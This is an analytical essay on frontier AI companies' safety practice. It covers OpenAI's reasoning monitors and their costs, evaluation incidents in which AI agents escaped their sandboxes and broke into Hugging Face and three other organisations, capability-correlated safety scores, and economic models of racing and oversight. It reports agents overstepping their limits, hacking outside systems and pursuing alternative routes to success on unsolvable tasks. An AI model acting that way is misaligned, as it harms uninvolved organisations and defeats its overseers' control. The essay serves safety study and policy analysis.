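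OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for the monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, not adjusting its weights. The 20% therefore applies only to the monitored inference, not to OpenAI's total compute or to a whole training run. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts is inference, but updating the model afterwards is not. If the attempts took 60% of a run's compute (an invented figure), monitoring them would add 12% to the compute used for the run.

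OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. It has not said how much of its inference it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead. Constantin reported that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring.

The monitoring works in stages, which keeps the cost down. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), and pass anything suspicious to larger and more expensive AI investigators. In simplified form:

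overhead = a + p × b

Here *a* is the compute used for the first check, *p* is the share of the work that it passes on, and *b* is the compute used to investigate that work. Both *a* and *b* are relative to the compute used to produce the work being examined. With invented values of a = 2%, p = 12% and b = 150%, the overhead is 2% + 0.12 × 150% = 20%. If the detectors passed on twice as much work, it would rise to 38%. A manager who is short of compute can therefore save a lot by setting the detectors to pass on less work, and nobody will notice a difference until the system misses something.

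Reading everything closely would be too expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models on an investigation covering some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments.

OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitors on the workloads it considered riskiest, namely internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, so price does not seem to be the main reason they were missing from the evaluations in July. That ranking looks odd now, since the evaluations combined a new model, a hacking task and reduced safeguards, but it made more sense to people who trusted the sandbox.

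### Coverage and upkeep

Monitoring will have gaps if it depends on teams remembering to set it up. Suppose a company runs 50 kinds of workload, each with its own team, and each team independently has a 95% chance of connecting its workload to the monitors. The chance that all 50 are connected is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the system instead monitors every workload by default, a workload is still covered if its team forgets about monitoring, and anyone who wants an exception has to ask for it.

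OpenAI has moved towards the second arrangement. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model in the July attack, it now requires reasoning monitors in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a stronger model still unreleased in August, the rule covers every use with tools. The requirement doesn't cover models less capable than Sol, though OpenAI says it aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

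Tests also need upkeep. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Some may be impossible, because not every software flaw gives an attacker a way in. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI concludes that the unsolved tasks were a significant reason the agents looked for other ways to succeed. Deleting all 198 would go too far, because the next model might solve some of them, and a test of maximum ability needs hard questions. Somebody has to examine the tasks one at a time and remove the broken ones. This is slow, unglamorous work of the kind that Repenning and Sterman found people drop under pressure.

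The sandbox had a similar problem. According to the technical report, validating a system once is not enough, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can together create a gap. The company is now building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly. A person could run these attacks too, but probably not after every change.

### Safeguards that stop at the product

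The need to measure a model's full ability justified turning off the classifiers, but not the safeguards that don't affect the result. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person affects the result only if someone stops the run. OpenAI's new rule requires monitors on such evaluations, so the company evidently agrees that monitoring is compatible with measuring full ability.

The fault in Anthropic's evaluations was simpler. Internet access had been left open in an outside firm's test environment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) names the firm as Irregular. Six runs led to the three break-ins, and four of those runs affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), as quoted by Willison (2026).

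The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Evidence of the first break-in had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, and the company could have run the same search in May with the methods it already had.

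When two companies split the work, each can also easily assume that the other has checked the network settings. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to find unknown flaws, Anthropic's models needed only an open connection. But *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that they, too, were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI described this as a general pattern, saying that models inside AI companies have not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

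Chan did not cite a specific case, and he called missing safeguards only "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents. His warning is still credible because both companies have acknowledged the gap in their own tests, though we can't tell from two companies how common it is elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such logs would be more useful if they recorded which safeguards were on at the time.

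Gioino also writes that OpenAI's monitoring "failed to flag" what the agents were doing. That wording could mislead, because the reasoning monitors were not running on these evaluations and the cybersecurity tool did raise alerts. OpenAI needed to switch on the monitors it already had and act on the alerts it was already getting, rather than build a better detector.

The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent failures, and the incidents are a fair test of that judgement. It looks right for Anthropic's three break-ins, since closing the connection would have prevented them. It is probably right for OpenAI's too, but only if the staff who received an earlier page had stopped the run, and on June 27 they had let a run continue. The Consensus adds that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make companies adopt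 them. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to require monitoring during training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

### When a safety score measures capability

A company can adopt a result promptly and still misjudge what it has gained, because some safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) gave this problem its name, which means presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

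They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They then reduced each model's scores to a single number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models. This capability score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Finally, they checked how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

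ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, assuming no ties. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety test, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. Such a test adds little information beyond the capability score. If the models instead rank 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 on the safety test, the squared differences add up to 22 and ρ is −0.1.

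The correlation with capability was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Scores on tests of jailbreak resistance did not correlate with capability in this way, and on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous. For calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the measure. The Brier score (lower is better) improved almost in step with capability, while root-mean-square calibration error was only weakly related to it.

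Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely any new safety test correlates with capability, and focus on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable. This is sensible advice for a safety team with limited compute, which should probably work on something other than truthfulness if the next model will be more truthful anyway.

The paper is open to good objections, though. A safety property that improves with capability is still worth having, and users benefit from a more truthful model even if safety research did not produce the improvement. A correlation across models also cannot show why the scores rise together. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case safety work would explain some of the improvement. And a low correlation with capability does not make a safety test good, since random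 scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The models and many of the tests in the study are now old, so its exact correlations are weak evidence about today's systems, but its question is still relevant. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning effort available. Extra reasoning usually makes a model more capable, and here it also made the model more likely to misbehave. Results like this count against the view that safety comes automatically with capability.

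A company can roughly correct for capability by comparing a model's safety score with the score its capability would predict. Suppose that among earlier models, each 10-point gain in capability came with an 8-point gain on a safety test. If a new model is 10 points more capable and scores 9 points higher on safety, the company could truthfully publicly announce a 9-point gain, but the earlier trend would predict eight of those points, and the remaining one could easily be chance.

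### Research that became routine

Some safety research has become standard practice, and one of the biggest successes also made a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Customers could see the difference, so the safety team did not have to argue for the method alone. But because the method also improved the product, it is hard to tell how much of its success counts as a gain in safety.

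Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* had less commercial appeal. They screen a model's inputs and outputs, and are trained on data generated from written rules about what is allowed. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, was the first author of the 2025 paper on them. An early version refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute. The improved version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

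In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4, as part of the stricter protections in its safety framework. The researchers had reduced the drawbacks to a level the company could accept, and the framework gave Anthropic a reason to adopt the classifiers before the launch. But a rule that applies at product launch does little for a model in an internal test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's public models had classifiers, but the models that broke into three organisations were running without them.

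OpenAI took about eight months to turn the reasoning monitors from the December 2025 paper into a compulsory safeguard. Engineers already had a working system to extend, and the break-in then removed the argument that evaluations were a low priority. OpenAI had another reason to hurry because it decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level of danger in its safety framework. It accepted research delays while moving workloads to more secure systems, and gave safety and alignment work priority in the move.

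Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape by an agent in late September and paused training again. Monitors are meant partly to catch escapes early, so an escape alone does not show that they failed. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how long the agent was loose before anyone noticed, and how much longer it took to stop it.

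## How rewards and competition affect safety effort

Before July 2026, someone at OpenAI could have gone through ExploitGym's unsolved tasks and removed the impossible ones. Even if this had prevented a break-in, that person would have had little evidence of it, whereas a colleague who spent the same weeks getting a product ready could have pointed to the launch.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In the simplest case, an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other.

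### A worked example

Suppose an engineer puts effort e₁ into product work and e₂ into safety work. Each unit of product work earns her a reward β, which could be a bonus, a promotion or a rise in the value of her shares. Nobody pays her for safety work, but she cares about it, and a unit of it is worth γ to her. Her effort costs her

½(e₁² + e₂²) + δ·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The number δ measures how much the tasks get in each other's way. If it is positive, more product work makes safety work more costly to her. She adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

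β = e₁ + δ·e₂

γ = e₂ + δ·e₁

Solving the two equations gives

e₁ = (β − δγ)/(1 − δ²)

e₂ = (γ − δβ)/(1 − δ²)

With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.6 (invented values, like the others in this example), the results are:

| Reward for product work (β) | Product effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

At a reward of 1.2, she does no safety work, even though she cares about safety the same amount in every row. So a company could hire sincere people and still get very little safety work out of them.

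The result doesn't hold if the tasks don't compete. If δ is zero, safety effort stays at 0.6 whatever the product reward. If δ is −0.5, each task makes the other easier, and raising the product reward β from 0.4 to 1 increases safety effort from 1.07 to 1.47. Training models on human preferences was safety work of this kind, because it also gave OpenAI a better product. Strong product rewards should therefore encourage safety work that customers notice and draw effort away from other safety work.

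If the company can measure safety work, it can pay the engineer for it. In the example, a safety bonus of 0.3 per unit restores safety effort to 0.53 even when β is 1. But if the bonus counts fixed vulnerabilities, the engineer has a reason to fix the easy ones and neglect the hard ones, just as they had a reason to neglect safety work when it was unmeasured.

The company could also weaken the product reward. Holmström and Milgrom used this idea to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the job. But here, cutting β from 1 back to 0.4 reduces the engineer's product effort by six-sevenths.

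They also suggested putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An engineer who did only safety work would supply 0.6 units from motivation alone, however well the company paid its product staff. This is a good argument for separate safety teams, but separating them doesn't ensure that their results are used. The people who run a training system usually have to do some work to connect a new monitor to it, and the company may not measure that work either.

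### Does paying for safety work?

Evidence from other industries is mixed. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) covers two mines where workers earned trading stamps for avoiding injuries that led to lost working time. Workers lost stamps if they or someone in their group got hurt, or if they failed to report an accident. Injuries and lost days fell sharply and stayed lower for years, and the savings far exceeded the cost of the stamps. These results are encouraging, but the two mines were not chosen at random, and the penalty for hiding an accident only works if someone finds out.

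In 2008, Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections that patients had caught there. A much larger study, *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee et al., 2012), examined data from 398 hospitals and health systems and detected no effect on infection rates, which had been falling long before the rule. The sums may have been too small to matter, or the penalty may never have reached the staff who insert and clean catheters.

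Rewards for low injury counts can also discourage people from reporting injuries. Experts warned the US Government Accountability Office of this, according to its report *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), but the two studies the office found on the question detected no such link.

The safety bonuses at Transocean, a drilling company, show more clearly why the choice of measure matters. In 2010, Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and 11 people died. The following spring, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures. Its executives received safety bonuses, which they later gave to a fund for the victims' families. The bonus formula used incident rates across all the company's operations, so a single catastrophe barely changed the result. An AI company that paid bonuses for a low rate of blocked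 agent actions could make the same mistake.

In 2024, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans and milestones. This mostly rewards people for taking safety measures, which managers can control and auditors can check. But outcomes may not improve if the plans cover the wrong threats.

### A model of the race

Competition gives companies a reason to reward product work heavily. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first transformative AI.

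Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

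Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

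The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

s = μ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster.

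The chance of disaster is higher if teams know more about their capabilities. These figures follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity at 1:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a smaller lead means less safety, which makes Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart more worrying. Making capabilities public can still lower the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56%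 if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all of them are public.

The model leaves out a lot, including repeated choices by teams, the possibility that safety improves the product, and everyone outside the race.

### Newer models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

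In the model, more resources speed up development regardless of the number of companies. Below the critical number of companies, the extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely, because companies spend enough of them on safety, but above that number they make a catastrophe more likely. If this is right, the same increase in a company's budget could help or harm depending on how many companies are competing, even if its managers are equally competent.

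*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead companies to launch prematurely, but that competition can also slow them down, because they may wait to learn from a rival's mistakes.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Equally capable companies can both pause while their capabilities are only moderately ahead of safety, but they race once the gap is large, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. This suggests that an agreement to slow down is easier to sustain early. Even when safety advances almost as quickly as capability, both companies racing at full speed can remain a stable outcome.

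Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what makes companies race, using the takeoff model from the work on compute. In the model, companies discount the future by 0.25% a month, so without competition they would accept a month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. With three companies competing, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. At the speed Gan assumes for the race, a month's delay would reduce hazard by 0.083, but the companies still don't delay. Gan attributes the remaining gap, between 0.0075 and 0.083, to the commercial prize for arriving first.

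Gan partly builds in that attribution by setting the strength of the contest so that the companies choose the assumed speed. If real executives race because they think the danger is small, the model would wrongly attribute the effect of their optimism to competition. The result also depends on how Gan divides responsibility between the two causes. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only 44% if that chance is 25%.

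In the 75% scenario, a common rule lowers the risk to 4.1% and lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a takeoff that long leaves about 0.06% of compute for capability research, so that research would nearly stop. If every company instead gave a quarter of its compute to safety but could still choose its speed, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

The models differ on how much one cautious company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's main case, rivals slow down only partly, and with a different prize they might not help at all. Real companies can also doubt that a rival will keep its word, so Gan's result seems the safer basis for planning.

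Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they published every capability advance immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information applies to a different case, in which teams learn how strong a rival is without gaining its abilities. As Gan acknowledges, real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals.

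### Who benefits from a safeguard

Even a company with no rivals would underinvest in some kinds of safety. If it considers only its own interests, it buys a safeguard when

k × p × L > C

Here *L* is the damage an incident would do, *p* is how much the safeguard lowers its probability, *k* is the share of the damage the company would bear, and *C* is the safeguard's cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $5 billion incident by one percentage point. This prevents $50 million of expected damage in total. A company that would bear 30% of the damage buys the safeguard because it avoids $15 million in expected losses, but a company that would bear 10% avoids only $5 million and does not buy it.

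A company bears more of the harm its AI causes when the victims are its own customers. If an agent deletes a client's files, the client can leave. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand, business and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Little of the harm falls on the company if the victims have no dealings with it and can't trace the harm back to it.

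At first, the harm from the Hugging Face break-in fell on others. It also hurt OpenAI once the company investigated and linked its own agents to the attack. Without that investigation, OpenAI might have borne almost none of the damage. Better detection by outsiders therefore gives companies a stronger self-interested reason to prevent incidents.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it would bear only a small share of the damage from the largest disasters. Investors recently valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion. If it caused $13 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least 90% of it. In the very worst case, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's shares and bonds would both be worthless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay in advance for some of the risk they impose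 on others.

Caution can also be good for business. When Anthropic declared its Mythos model too dangerous for public release in April 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could benefit the company in the long run, because it showed potential customers and investors that Anthropic had a powerful model and was handling it responsibly. The decision may have been right, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss for safety.

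### Launch dates

Competition affects safety teams most directly through deadlines. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported anonymous employees' claims that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A year later, in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Cristina Criddle reported, also from anonymous sources, that the time given to testers had fallen from months to days. OpenAI said automation and other efficiencies had made testing faster.

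Both replies could be true, since a good automated test may do in a day what used to take a month, so a shorter testing period is ambiguous. Clearer evidence would be testers asking for more time and not getting it, or the company setting the launch date before anyone knew the results.

There is also evidence on the other side. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, had just said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A partial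 release like this is probably easier to approve than a full delay, because the company can collect most of the revenue while holding back the part it considers most dangerous.

### Shares and stock listings

Shares link employees' wealth to the company's value. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of her employer's stock and expects a delay to lower the price by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000, while most of the benefit would go to strangers. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which removes their personal gain from those shares. But they still have a reason to want a high share price, because it would make their donations worth more.

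Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would change the paperwork. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

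A stock listing adds investors who watch every quarter's sales. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said Anthropic wanted investors' money for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this a slowdown and blames it partly on the quality of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and it will not slow frontier development on its own. This is one commentator's interpretation of a long legal document, but it describes a company whose income depends on having the best recent model.

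Anthropic's costs make delays harder still. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of contracts commits it to paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available. Those payments would total about $4.3 billion over a six-week delay. Anthropic can't save that money by training more slowly, though the money isn't wasted if the chips serve customers or run safety experiments in the meantime.

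But Anthropic isn't desperate for money. In June 2026, before its share sale, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the SpaceXAI payments for more than three years. According to its filing, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so ordinary shareholders can't easily force a change of policy, though they can still sell. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had settled at around $1.3 trillion when Scripps News reported the delay to its next training run. AI shares were falling generally at the time, so the drop doesn't show what investors thought of its safety policy.

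Scripps News also reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is better evidence than the withholding of Mythos, because Amodei called the delays costly and the company now risked disappointing public shareholders. But it came in the first weeks after a very successful listing, when money was unusually plentiful.

### Slowing down together

If one company achieves little by slowing down alone, the obvious answer is for several to slow down together, and AI executives increasingly favour this in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Altman told staff at a September meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people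 who were there.

Competition law may be an obstacle to a joint pause, because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. In a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished, two anonymous people said OpenAI and Anthropic feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to a pause. The fear is reasonable, since a joint delay could keep prices high and new products off the market. But companies can also use it as an excuse, and the law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself or asking a government to set a common limit.

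Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may want such limits for selfish reasons, because a common rule spares them from sacrificing safety to keep up. Critics of intervention suspect that leading companies want rules to protect themselves from newcomers. A company could have either motive even if its executives are sincerely worried. A better way to judge a rule is by whether it restricts its supporters at least as much as their smaller rivals.

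### The reported split between staff and managers

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described internal debates about safety at the two companies, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

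OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It gave a delay in pretraining as an example.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* simplified Mills' account into a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives. In the original, insiders also disagree with each other about whether the problem has a solution. It is hard to tell from the number of sources how common their view is. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so even if all the sources worked there, they would be about 0.5% of its staff. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

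Some employees have voiced similar worries under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These statements confirm that serious concern exists inside the companies, but not that managers put profit first. That charge is about motives and still rests on anonymous testimony.

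The multitask model offers a less sinister explanation for part of the disagreement. Managers see sales figures and rivals' launches every day, while safety researchers see transcripts of models misbehaving. Each group can be honest and still give too much weight to what it sees. Amodei promised after the listing not to yield to business or political pressure, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Outsiders could test that promise if Anthropic disclosed cases where its safety staff had asked for a delay and what managers decided.

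## Who can delay or stop a model

Whether safety staff can get a model delayed depends partly on who has the authority to decide. Frontier AI companies' published rules give that authority to particular people or committees. But these decision-makers may know too little about a model to disagree with the team that built it.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority often belongs to whoever has the information. A board that can veto a launch but sees only the product team's slides has formal authority but little real authority.

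### How much the overseers know

Their model fits an AI launch quite well. A project team recommends one of several options, such as launching now, launching with limits or waiting. Overseers have the formal right to choose. The overseers have probability *E* of learning enough to judge the options for themselves, and the team has probability *e* of doing so.

Informed overseers choose what they think best. Uninformed overseers accept the team's advice, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the team's interests overlap with theirs to some extent. If nobody is informed, the company does nothing. So the team in effect decides with probability

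(1 − E) × e

| | Overseers decide | Team in effect decides | Nobody knows enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.45 | 60% | 18% | 22% |

Raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the team's real authority without changing anyone's formal powers. The more the two sides disagree, the more this matters. If the team's choice would suit the overseers 70% of the time, the overseers approve something they would have rejected if informed in about 22% of all cases when *E* is 0.2, and in about 11% when it is 0.6.

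The bottom row shows the drawback of closer oversight. People who expect their superiors to overrule them have less reason to study the options. In the simplest version of the model, the team's effort is proportional to 1 − E, so *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and more than a fifth of the time nobody knows enough. Aghion and Tirole assume that the company then does nothing, which would be fine if the AI model were dangerous. But a company with a fixed launch date may go ahead unless somebody objects, and then a dangerous model could be launched because nobody knew enough to object.

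They also expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superiors have too much to review or too little time. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*, a Reuters report, says that before the Hugging Face incident OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. *E* falls under such a load, even if job titles stay the same.

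### Decision rights on paper

The table compares the main published rules of OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework and its later additions), Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and Google DeepMind (the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk | Staff write reports for the Safety Advisory Group | Staff write reports, sometimes with outside reviewers | Staff test the model and write a safety case |
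| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The same staff and reviewers | The same staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate governance bodies |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board | Not specified |
| Is training covered? | Yes, most strictly at the "Critical" level | Yes, but the duty to delay is conditional | Mainly protection of the weights |
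| Is internal use covered? | Yes | Yes | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's chair and its members, who serve one year at a time. An adviser who keeps recommending delay could lose the post within a year, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

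OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, which oversees major releases, according to OpenAI's update on voluntary commitments (2025). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. This formal power is strong, but the committee gets much of its information from the managers it oversees, so its real authority depends on whether it can check what they report.

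OpenAI's rules leave more to judgement now than in 2023. Under the 2023 version, the company scored each model's risk after safeguards. It could deploy only models scoring "medium" or below and continue developing only those scoring "high" or below, as MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can deploy a model with "High" capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive makes the final decision on whether they do. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not rise much.

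Two newer OpenAI documents extend these rules. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part but isn't required to. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

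There is also a dispute about who now does OpenAI's assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, the Safety Advisory Group lost its most obvious source of independent expertise in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in.

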